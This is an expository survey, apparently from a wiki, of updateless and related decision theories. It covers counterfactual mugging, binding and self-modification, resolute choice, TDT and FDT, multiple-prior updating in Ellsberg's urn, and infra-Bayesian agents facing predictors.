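A team whose members share a goal but not their information is formally the same as one agent that forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this reading of imperfect recall, which goes back to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. Results about forgetful agents therefore apply to such teams, including Psy-Kosh's donors.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, connect these problems to polynomials such as the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*². An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum of the polynomial. CDT with generalised thirding approves a policy exactly when no small change to its probabilities has a first-order benefit. Finding the global maximum is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Finding a policy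 that CDT approves is probably easier, but no fast method is known for it either.

At least one such policy always exists. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) proves this for games with any number of players, and *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves a similar result for players who treat their other selves' choices as fixed. Ordinary Nash equilibria don't always exist in these games.

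Having an opponent makes the search harder still. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reviews earlier results, including Koller and Megiddo's proof that finding the best guaranteed payoff without randomising is complete for a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. Other researchers used the link with teams to study bidding in bridge, where partners hold different cards.

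The difficulty depends on what the agent forgets. Researchers already knew a fast method for games with A-loss recall, in which a player's memory lapses all trace back to forgetting its own earlier actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the method to some other games by converting them into this form. Such results matter to programmers, who often shrink large games by letting a simulated player forget details. These simplified versions have outperformed ones in which the player remembers everything.

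## Which other decision theories reach the same choices, and how?

An agent can pay in counterfactual mugging without following UDT. An agent that updates will still pay if it bound itself early enough. Some philosophers have proposed that an agent should follow its best earlier plan even when nothing binds it, and Yudkowsky developed two theories close to Dai's. These approaches differ mostly on problems that began before the agent had thought about them.

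### When would a CDT or EDT agent bind itself?

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging scans the agent in detail, then tosses the coin and announces the result. At some point the agent gets one chance to bind itself to pay on heads. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* works out what each kind of agent would do. The figures below are the agent's expected gains from binding itself.

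| When the chance comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Binds itself (+$4,950) | Binds itself (+$4,950) |
| After the scan, before the agent learns how the coin landed | Declines (−$50) | Binds itself (+$4,950) |
| After the agent learns that the coin landed heads | Declines (−$100) | Declines (−$100) |

After the scan, the CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed. It declines to bind itself because doing so can't affect whether it gets the $10,000 and has an even chance of costing it $100. The EDT agent takes its decision to bind itself as evidence that the scan showed an agent of that kind, so it agrees to do so at any time until it sees the coin. The entry adds that this correlation is usually part of the set-up and doesn't follow from EDT itself. An EDT agent that didn't think its choice was evidence about the scan would also decline.

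Binding can also save an EDT agent from a mistake that a CDT agent does not make. In a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. The EDT agent backs the Red Sox after either announcement, because it would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. It loses $7 on average over the ten games. The CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and wins $7 on average. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the announcements would also back the Yankees.

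Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that failures like these don't count against a decision theory if they happen only to agents that can't bind themselves. In their example, which has no predictor, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

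Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. Letting Eve bind herself adds options and so changes the problem, and doing well in the new problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, makes a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker. A CDT agent with enough charm could talk the driver into a rescue, but nobody would conclude that the driver punishes CDT agents for lacking charm.

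### What does a self-modifying agent turn into?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself to a whole policy at once. LessWrong contributors call the resulting agent "son of CDT" or "son of EDT", depending on which theory the original agent followed.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a CDT agent knows that it is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. It rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it leaves its code unchanged. It treats the copy's decision as independent of its own, so both defect and get 1.

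An agent that rewrites itself generally adopts the policy that looks best under its theory and beliefs at the time. Son of CDT therefore does well in problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it, such as retro blackmail, where the researcher already has the original source code.

Son of EDT can differ from UDT when a choice depends on something the agent saw before it rewrote itself. Suppose an EDT agent sees a coin land heads on Sunday and rewrites itself on Monday, its first chance to do so. On Tuesday, a predictor tosses another coin. It asks for $100 on heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent pays on heads, because on Monday that policy had an expected value of $4,950. It didn't need to foresee this game, because it could adopt a general rule for everything it had yet to observe. On Wednesday,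 another predictor offers the same game based on Sunday's coin and asks for $100 because it landed heads. Son of EDT refuses, because by Monday the agent already gave tails on Sunday a probability of zero. A UDT agent whose prior gives both coins even odds pays both predictors. An EDT agent that never had the chance to rewrite itself, or never thought of doing so, refuses both.

### Can an agent follow a plan without binding itself?

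In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice. A resolute agent identifies the best plan, resolves to follow it, and does so even if another act later looks better. A resolute hitchhiker who works out in the desert that paying is the best plan will pay in town, without needing a contract or a code change.

Greene points out that the agent has to know about the problem in time to make a resolution. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it has made no resolution and refuses to pay. McClennen allowed in a footnote that what an agent *would* have resolved might count too, but didn't develop the idea. Sylvester Kollin notes that people interpret resolute choice in different ways, and that McClennen in his book sometimes treats it as an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes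 as a way of taking the earlier stages of a problem into account.

Meacham describes a rule that needs no actual resolution, called cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent values each strategy S by

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w), summed over every possible world w

and then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Here u is utility and ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence (its prior) in world w on the supposition that it follows S. In the evidential version this is an ordinary conditional probability, and in the causal version it reflects only what following S would bring about.

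This rule is very close to UDT1.1. The agent's current beliefs are an input to the strategy but aren't used to rank strategies. The agent needs no willpower or foresight, so under the evidential version it pays in counterfactual mugging even if it has never considered such a game. Meacham offers the rule mainly as a counterexample to the claim that every theory leads agents to disaster if they can't bind themselves, and admits that it has odd results. For example, under this rule an alcoholic who would probably start drinking at the local bar should go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

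Meacham considers it arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all. Greene objects that an agent with no evidence wouldn't know the date either. Suppose the hitchhiker uses causal expected utility and gives probability *q* to its being earlier than the driver's prediction. A plan of paying can cause a rescue only in that case, so it is worthwhile only if *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds the price. At *q* = 0.5 the hitchhiker would refuse to pay $600,000 for its life, however well the driver reads faces. (The evidential version avoids this, since the plan is evidence about the prediction whenever it was made.)

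Greene's remedy is inceptive maximization, in which the agent follows the plan that would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning, either of its life or of everything. Evaluating plans from a later point can give a different answer, because it ignores their effect on predictions already made. Suppose two psychologists, each right 90% of the time, predict whether the agent will accept $1,000. The first gives it $1 billion if she expects it to accept, and the second later gives it $1 million if he expects it to refuse. Evaluated between the two predictions, refusing is worth $900,000 and accepting $101,000. Evaluated before both, accepting is worth about $900 million and refusing about $101 million.

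### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky called precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best" and wanted a theory that would not need them. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how both are built, but hasn't worked out the answer, can see 56,088 on the Mars calculator and learn what the Venus calculator shows, even though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, also needs a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with an arrow to each calculator.

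An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) represents the output of its own decision computation as a node in the graph in the same way. To evaluate an act, it sets that node to the act and follows the arrows to everything that depends on it, including any copy or simulation of the agent. Like UDT1, it therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also drinks the coffee, as UDT1 does, because no arrow runs from its computation to the gene.

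TDT still updates on what the agent has seen, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. But Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems it solves. Judging by the graph, the cases differ because the hitchhiker's rescue depends on the output of its computation and the coin flip doesn't. When the hitchhiker supposes that it would refuse to pay, it also supposes that the driver left it in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, heads stays fixed, so paying can't win the agent the $10,000.

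Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the node for the agent's decision function but evaluates it without first updating on the observation, so the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The published version chooses an output for the present input, as UDT1 does. In some later accounts, FDT chooses a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does.

People close to the theory disagree about whether the name "FDT" includes updateful versions. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski treats FDT as a framework that may or may not be updateless, and equates the updateful version with TDT. Rob Bensinger replies that FDT was meant to cover only approaches like UDT.

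### An agent that suspects it is a simulation

An updateful agent has another reason to pay if it suspects that it is a simulation. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, the simulation also sees heads and hears the request. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents that allow for this possibility can reach the same conclusion as UDT.

Suppose the predictor runs the simulation only when the coin lands tails, since only then does it need a forecast. Heads leads to one request to the real agent, and tails to one request to the simulation. An agent that hears the request should therefore give each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, paying wins $10,000 for the real agent. If it is real, paying costs $100. For a CDT agent, then, paying is worth

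0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

which is the ex ante value. Seeing heads no longer rules out tails, so updating leaves the reward in the calculation. The agent doesn't need to be very suspicious, either. If it gives probability *s* to being the simulation, paying is worthwhile once 10,000*s* exceeds 100 × (1 − *s*), which happens when *s* is about 1%. If the predictor runs the simulation before every toss instead, a simulated payment leads to a reward only half the time, and the threshold is about 2%.

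The argument fails if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. It might instead prove a theorem about the agent's source code, or read the agent's face, as the hitchhiker's driver does. The agent then knows that it is real, so an updateful CDT or EDT agent refuses to pay, while UDT1 can still pay.

It also fails if the agent cares only about itself. A selfish simulation gains nothing when the real agent receives $10,000. If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, paying is worth 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −$50, so it refuses. If the simulation values each dollar that goes to the real agent at *k* dollars of its own, paying is worthwhile only when *k* is above 0.01.

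An agent that compares policies doesn't need to doubt that it is real. Soares and Fallenstein remark that it acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the blackmailer's virus or was part of the blackmailer's prediction.

### Updating and causation are separate choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies these theories by whether the agent updates on its observation and whether it treats an option as evidence, as a physical cause, or as the output of a computation with logical effects.

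In a mechanised causal graph, every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism for the agent's act is its policy. In the transparent boxes problem, an arrow runs from the policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what is in the box. An updateful agent evaluates acts with the observation held fixed, while an updateless agent evaluates policies and leaves the observation open. Either agent can condition on the act or policy it is evaluating, as EDT does, or intervene on it, which means setting its value and cutting the arrows into it.

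| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take B | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Take B | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take B | Take B | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take B | Take B | Defect |
| FDT | Take B | Take B | Cooperate |

With the transparent boxes, the answer depends only on whether the agent updates. Against a copy there is nothing to observe, and the answer depends only on how the agent treats its options. Updateless CDT defects there because its policy doesn't physically cause the copy's policy. It takes only box B in Newcomb's problem, where its policy does cause the prediction. (Updateful FDT takes both transparent boxes because it holds the full box fixed, so it is stricter than the TDT that Yudkowsky describes as paying the driver.)

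MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss counterfactual mugging, but the same formulas give the answers for it. The three updateful theories recommend refusing to pay, while the three updateless ones recommend paying provided that the predictor examines the agent's policy directly.

To be updateless, an agent must both compare policies and stop conditioning on what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that compares "pay on heads" with "refuse on heads" but still conditions on having seen heads will refuse, just as it would if it compared acts. Demski gave this problem as an example when Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case that separates the two steps.

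Dai's UDT is updateless, and Dai intended it to judge options evidentially, treating each option as an algorithm's output instead of a physical act. MacDermott and colleagues would rather group UDT with FDT, because it seems to differ from updateless EDT in problems like the one where a brain lesion makes people smoke. They expect updateless EDT and FDT to disagree only in such problems, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

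FDT requires a graph of logical effects. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would discover what belongs in such a graph, and Yudkowsky also acknowledged gaps in how to draw one. Dai's formula needs only the probabilities that the mathematical intuition supplies, not a graph. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* quotes Soares's recollection that Dai hoped to get these probabilities by conditioning on a distribution that covers uncertainty about mathematical facts, and so didn't endorse FDT's focus on causal graphs. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

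## Is there an update rule that never overturns the best plan?

An agent might also keep to its plan by updating with a different rule. Economists developed such rules for agents with several priors, whose plans ordinary updating can overturn even in problems with no predictors, copies or memory loss.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg described bets on an urn like this in 1961. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

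In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit them. The agent has a set of priors, calculates a bet's expected utility under each one, and values the bet at the lowest of these values. Here the agent has one prior for each possible number of black balls, *k*, from 0 to 60. The prize is worth 1.

| Bet | Expected utility with *k* black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30/90 | 1/3 |
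| Black | *k*/90 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 60/90 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | (90 − *k*)/90 | 1/3 |

Now suppose that yellow wins whatever the agent does, and that the agent hears whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between red and black. Its best plan is to choose black, which is a bet on "black or yellow". It then hears that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. The probability of red becomes 30/(30 + *k*), which is at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be as low as 0. The agent switches to red, and so follows a policy worth 1/3 instead of 2/3.

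With a single prior, the agent could ignore the yellow branch, which pays the same whichever colour it chooses, but with a set of priors it can't. Fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so yellow hedges a bet on black. Before the draw, the same value of *k* must apply to the whole bet. After the update, the worst case for black is *k* = 0, even though at that value the agent would have had a two-thirds chance of winning the prize on yellow.

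The plan and the update conflict as they do in counterfactual mugging, although here the agent's act has no effect on the other branch. If yellow lost instead of winning, the best plan would be to choose red. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two problems offer identical bets, so an agent that satisfies consequentialism must choose the same colour in both and abandon one of its plans.

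### Updating only some of the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) gave the first rules that let an agent keep both of Ellsberg's preferences and still carry out its plans. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, selected according to its plan and the options it had. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes one of these rules roughly as follows.

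1. Find the priors under which the plan would be best if the agent had only that prior.
2. Find the lowest posterior value of the planned act under any of those priors.
3. Update every prior that gives the planned act at least this value, and drop the others.

If yellow wins, the plan is to choose black, which is best when there are at least 30 black balls. The lowest posterior value of black is then 1/2, so the agent keeps the priors from *k* = 30 to *k* = 60. Black is now worth 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent still chooses black. If yellow loses, the plan is to choose red. The agent keeps the priors from *k* = 0 to *k* = 30, which make red worth 1/2 and black worth 0.

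Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't always keep the prior with exactly 30 black balls and forget about its plan, even though that prior is in both sets. This fails if there is a third option that pays the same amount, say 0.6, on red and on black. Neither plan changes, since the new option's worst case is 0.2 if yellow loses and 0.6 if yellow wins. But once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, this option is worth 0.6 for certain. Red beats it only with fewer than 20 black balls, and black beats it only with more than 45, so no prior supports both plans.

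In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) extended the approach to agents that dislike unknown odds but consider more than the worst case. In their example, with the colours changed to match this urn, the agent thinks 20 and 40 black balls are equally likely. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives 20 black balls a probability of 0.417. Their rule gives 0.459 if the agent planned to bet on red and 0.376 if it planned to bet on black. They argue that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would want one of this kind, because no other rule does better by its original preferences.

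### Is it reasonable for beliefs to depend on the plan?

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that an agent should be embarrassed by Ellsberg's preferences once it sees what they lead to when information arrives. They objected that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent distorts its beliefs to protect its plan, and that this makes it sensitive to sunk costs.

For example, suppose the prize is $10 and yellow wins only if the agent invests beforehand. If investing costs $3, the best plan is to invest and choose black, which has a worst case of $3.67. If it costs $4, the best plan is to keep the money and choose red, which has a worst case of $3.33. So when the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, its choice of colour depends on whether it has already spent the money.

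Siniscalchi replies that the cost matters only because it determines which plan is best, and that the whole purpose of the approach is to fit beliefs to the plan. A theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to represent every attitude to unknown odds, but not all three. On this view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing a preference about which one to give up.

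Siniscalchi would give up dynamic consistency. The agent updates all its priors, foresees that it will switch to red, and plans around this. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 of the prize to choose before hearing about the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this an aversion to information, but Siniscalchi says that the agent is paying for commitment. He supports this with a case in which information is useful. Without the information, the agent must bet on either "red or yellow" or black, and can get at most 1/3. With it, the agent can get 2/3 if it can commit to betting on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black otherwise. If it can't commit, it will choose red when the ball isn't yellow and end up with 1/3 again, losing the whole 1/3 that the information could have added.

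Siniscalchi has a different objection to Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. Suppose the agent also knows that the urn holds at most 31 black balls. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it keeps only *k* = 30 and *k* = 31 if yellow would have won, but every *k* from 0 to 30 if yellow would have lost. It has the same evidence about the urn in both cases, yet it treats the odds as almost known in the first and very uncertain in the second. That seems a more serious problem than sensitivity to sunk costs, because uncertainty about the urn should depend on evidence about the urn.

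### Moving the other branches into a constant

An infra-Bayesian agent gets the same consistency without dropping any priors. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, came up with most of the theory, and Diffractor wrote it up with her in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent can't have a complete model of a world that contains the agent and things more complex than it. But the agent may know some regularity, for example that every second bit it observes is 0. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that regularity, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case, as if an adversary called Murphy picked the distribution that is worst for the agent.

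To make updating consistent, they replace each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* gives each outcome a weight, like a probability distribution, but the weights need not sum to one. The constant *b* is utility that the agent counts whatever it does now. An act's value under a pair is *b* plus the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its weight in *m*. The agent judges each act by the lowest value any pair gives it. When the agent makes an observation, it does the following:

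1. In each pair, it removes from *m* the outcomes that the observation rules out.
2. It multiplies each removed weight by the utility its plan would have yielded there, and adds the result to *b*.
3. It shifts and rescales the values from all the pairs in the same way, so that the worst achievable value is 0 and the best is 1.

In Ellsberg's urn, each prior starts with *b* = 0. If yellow wins and the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, the update moves the weight on yellow, (60 − *k*)/90, into *b*. The table shows three of the 61 pairs.

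| Black balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of choosing black | Value of choosing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30/90 | 0 | 60/90 | 60/90 | 90/90 |
| 30 | 30/90 | 30/90 | 30/90 | 60/90 | 60/90 |
| 60 | 30/90 | 60/90 | 0 | 60/90 | 30/90 |

Black is worth 2/3 in the worst case and red 1/3, as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The third step changes nothing here, because the values already run from 0 to 1. If yellow loses, the constants are all 0, and the agent chooses red as planned.

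Updating each prior separately fails because it discards the constant and because it rescales each prior by that prior's own probability of the observation, which removes the information about how much the yellow branch mattered under each prior. With only one prior, the constant adds the same amount to every act and the third step removes it, which leaves ordinary Bayesian updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993. The main novelty was combining the rule with the theory of how agents learn by acting.

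The agent has to know what it would have done in the branches it has ruled out. In an example from the same introduction, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two reward schemes applies and has no probabilities for them. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

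Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the agent updates and ignores the other branch, both answers have a worst case of 0. If it instead counts that branch, and would have said "tails" there, the constants are 0.5 for the first scheme and 0.25 for the second. Saying "tails" now is then worth at least 0.5 and saying "heads" at least 0.25, so it should say "tails". If it would have said "heads" there, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and it should say "heads", which is worth at least 0.25, while "tails" has a worst case of 0.

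*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the sequence, proves that the updated agent ranks its remaining options as it would have at the start, with the rest of its policy held fixed. So updating never overturns the best plan, but it doesn't repair a bad one. An agent that would say "heads" on tails gets at most 0.25 in the worst case, while one that says "tails" on both sides gets 0.5. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, the updated agent gives up consequentialism.

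### What happens when there is a predictor?

Diffractor and Kosoy convert a predictor problem into a set of ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction built in, that respond only to the agent's acts. They add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana, if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment where the agent could receive this reward.

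Counterfactual mugging becomes two environments, one where the predictor expects the agent to pay and one where it expects the agent to refuse. If the agent's policy is to pay, the second environment gives the agent a 50% chance of Nirvana, so Murphy picks the first, where paying is worth $4,950. If the policy is to refuse, Murphy picks the second, where refusing is worth $0.

The agent still pays after it sees heads. Without the final rescaling, the constant is 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000 in the environment that predicts payment and $0 in the other. Paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = $4,950 in the first environment and leads to Nirvana in the second. Refusing leads to Nirvana in the first and is worth $0 in the second. The worst case is therefore $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, the same as before the toss.

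The trick fails with the transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent would take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if B is empty. Murphy can pick the environment where the agent is predicted to always take both. Box B is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This matches the prediction, and the agent never sees the full box that would let it prove the prediction wrong. An agent that always takes both boxes also gets $1,000, so the theory no longer favours the better policy.

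This case violates a condition called pseudocausality. The condition requires that if Murphy can bring about a probability distribution over histories under one policy, Murphy can also bring it about under any other policy that acts the same way in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability. With the transparent boxes, Murphy can bring about "B is empty and the agent takes both" if the agent always takes both. The policy of taking only B when it is full and both when B is empty acts the same way in that history, so pseudocausality requires the history to be possible under that policy too, but a perfect predictor makes it impossible.

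Informally, an agent whose policy the predictor gets wrong must have some chance of reaching a situation where it can show the mistake. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because the coin can land heads whatever the prediction. Newcomb's problem and evidential blackmail also meet it. Parfit's hitchhiker does not if the driver predicts perfectly, because an agent that the driver wrongly expects to refuse dies in the desert before it can pay. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, perfect predictors cause trouble when the agent must make a good situation worse in order to reach it, but not when it makes a bad situation worse in order to prevent it. Counterfactual blackmail is of the second kind, because if the researcher wrongly expects payment, the agent receives the demand and can refuse.

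The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker meet the condition again if the predictor has a small chance of error, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy. With a finite reward, the size of the chance matters. Suppose the driver is wrong 1% of the time and Nirvana is worth $1,000,000, the same as the hitchhiker's life. If the hitchhiker would pay, Murphy can pick the environment in which the driver predicts refusal. The hitchhiker then has only a 1% chance of reaching town, which makes paying worth $10,000. Refusing is also worth $10,000, so the hitchhiker has no reason to pay. For paying to be worth its full $989,010, Nirvana would have to be worth nearly $100 million.

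The restriction applies only if the agent has to represent its beliefs as a set of ordinary environments. It can instead assign a set of pairs directly to each policy, or assign an infinitesimal probability to situations that a perfect predictor rules out. The post proves that an agent of the first kind chooses the same policy as UDT when it knows exactly how the world responds to policies, provided that choices in the far future have little effect on the present. If it is unsure which of several such worlds it is in, it chooses the policy with the best worst case. The theory as the post presents it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver, because it requires the agent to remember its history.

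Ordinary environments are still attractive because practical learning algorithms are easier to design for them. Brittany Gelb's later introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, treats predictor problems as repeated and uses pseudocausality to relate the best policy in the converted problem to that in the original. In the discussion of Dai's post *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever*, Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents already behave much like UDT agents in pseudocausal problems that they can learn, but might depart from UDT when trading with worlds in which they never existed. Dai remained sceptical because approaches to philosophical problems that look close to success often raise new problems.

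## Is it rational to pay once the coin has landed?

In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. After heads, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nobody disputes these figures, only which one should guide an agent that has seen heads and now faces the predictor.

The case for refusing is that the $10,000 was only on offer if the coin landed tails, and handing over $100 won't change how it landed. Even *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023), which is broadly sympathetic to updateless choice, grants that it means doing something that looks bad from one's current perspective.

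Supporters of paying reply that the agent would have chosen this policy before the toss, and that agents who follow it do better on average. *Cheating Death in Damascus* claims more generally that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when accurate predictors are present. Dai went further in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), treating it as an objective truth that Bayesian updating is sometimes wrong. A commenter there called not updating "strictly superior" because it lets an agent make decisions it otherwise couldn't. But these arguments all rely on ex ante value, and someone who refuses to pay thinks the tails branch stopped counting when the coin landed heads.

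The argument from self-modification is instead based on the refuser's own decision theory. A CDT or EDT agent that foresaw the game early enough would bind itself to pay. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. But a refuser can agree that binding oneself would have been wise and still hold that an unbound agent should keep its money.

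### Four reasons to act like an updateless agent

Stastny asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as it recommends, and separates four motivations.

An agent can make a general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to, had it known about the problem. A CDT agent that does this becomes son of CDT, and an EDT agent becomes son of EDT. This commitment gives an agent no reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem, meaning it met the predictor before it could commit. Son of CDT also refuses to pay if the predictor made its prediction before the agent committed, while son of EDT can still pay.

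An agent may also care about what happens in the tails world, perhaps because it thinks that world exists. If it values a dollar there at more than a cent here, the $10,000 outweighs the $100. This gives an agent born into the problem a reason to pay, but an orthodox CDT agent still refuses because its payment has no effect in the other world.

The third reason to pay is that the agent may suspect it is a simulation, which can persuade even a CDT agent. Stastny points out several difficulties. Fully simulating a very capable agent would take a lot of computation, and a coarser copy that needs less might choose differently. The predictor could also simulate a version of the agent with another goal, such as making staplers instead of paperclips, and then neither version would care about helping the other. Nesov's problem also requires the predictor to be strictly honest, which it is not if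 it tells a simulation that the coin has landed heads.

Finally, someone may adopt UDT because every alternative seems to fail somewhere. Stastny attributes most of this argument's force to distrust of how updateful agents must reason about their own place in the world, since such reasoning can expose them to Dutch books. One reader replied that nobody can avoid this kind of reasoning, because forming beliefs about the world requires some view of how likely one was to exist in it.

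The motivations support paying in different cases. The last column replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of π is even.

| Motivation | Agent born into the problem | CDT agent | Digit of π instead of a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitment | No | Yes, if the forecast comes later | Yes, if the agent didn't know the digit when it committed |
| Caring about the other world | Yes, if it is confident enough that the world exists | No | No, unless it cares about impossible worlds |
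| Suspecting a simulation | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Rejecting the alternatives | Yes | Has to give up CDT | Left open |

Only the fourth motivation requires the agent to drop its earlier views about decisions, and it leaves the agent without guidance on which prior to use.

### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, describes Joe, who gives in to a threat from Tom and then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats whatever the cost. Tom can see the change and leaves him alone. Later Tom slips up and threatens Joe again, Joe ignores him, and disaster follows. Chappell thinks it was wise to take the pill but foolish to ignore that threat.

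Standard game theory makes a similar distinction. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says she will track Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob knows she would do it, he won't steal, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. But game theorists rule this equilibrium out, because once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave Alice worse off. UDT allows it if Bob rarely steals from people like her.

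In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to someone who has already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He accepts that an agent may be better off if disposed to refuse, but denies that this makes refusing rational.

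One reply is that the case can't arise, because if the blackmailer never errs, a person who would refuse never gets the demand. Schwarz answers that he meant a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could still get the demand.

Another reader objected that FDT would pay such a small sum if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 whenever they predict payment, their predictions are right with probability *r*, and ruin costs $100,000. Paying then costs $1 × *r* on average, and refusing costs $100,000 × (1 − *r*), so refusing is better only if *r* is above about 0.99999. This makes FDT's advice look much less reckless, though Schwarz can still pick a blackmailer who is more accurate than that.

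The LessWrong user dxu argued that Schwarz assumes too quickly that the person facing the demand is real. The blackmailer has to consider what the victim would do, so the person in the story might be the hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 from neutral premises.

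### Are the two sides answering different questions?

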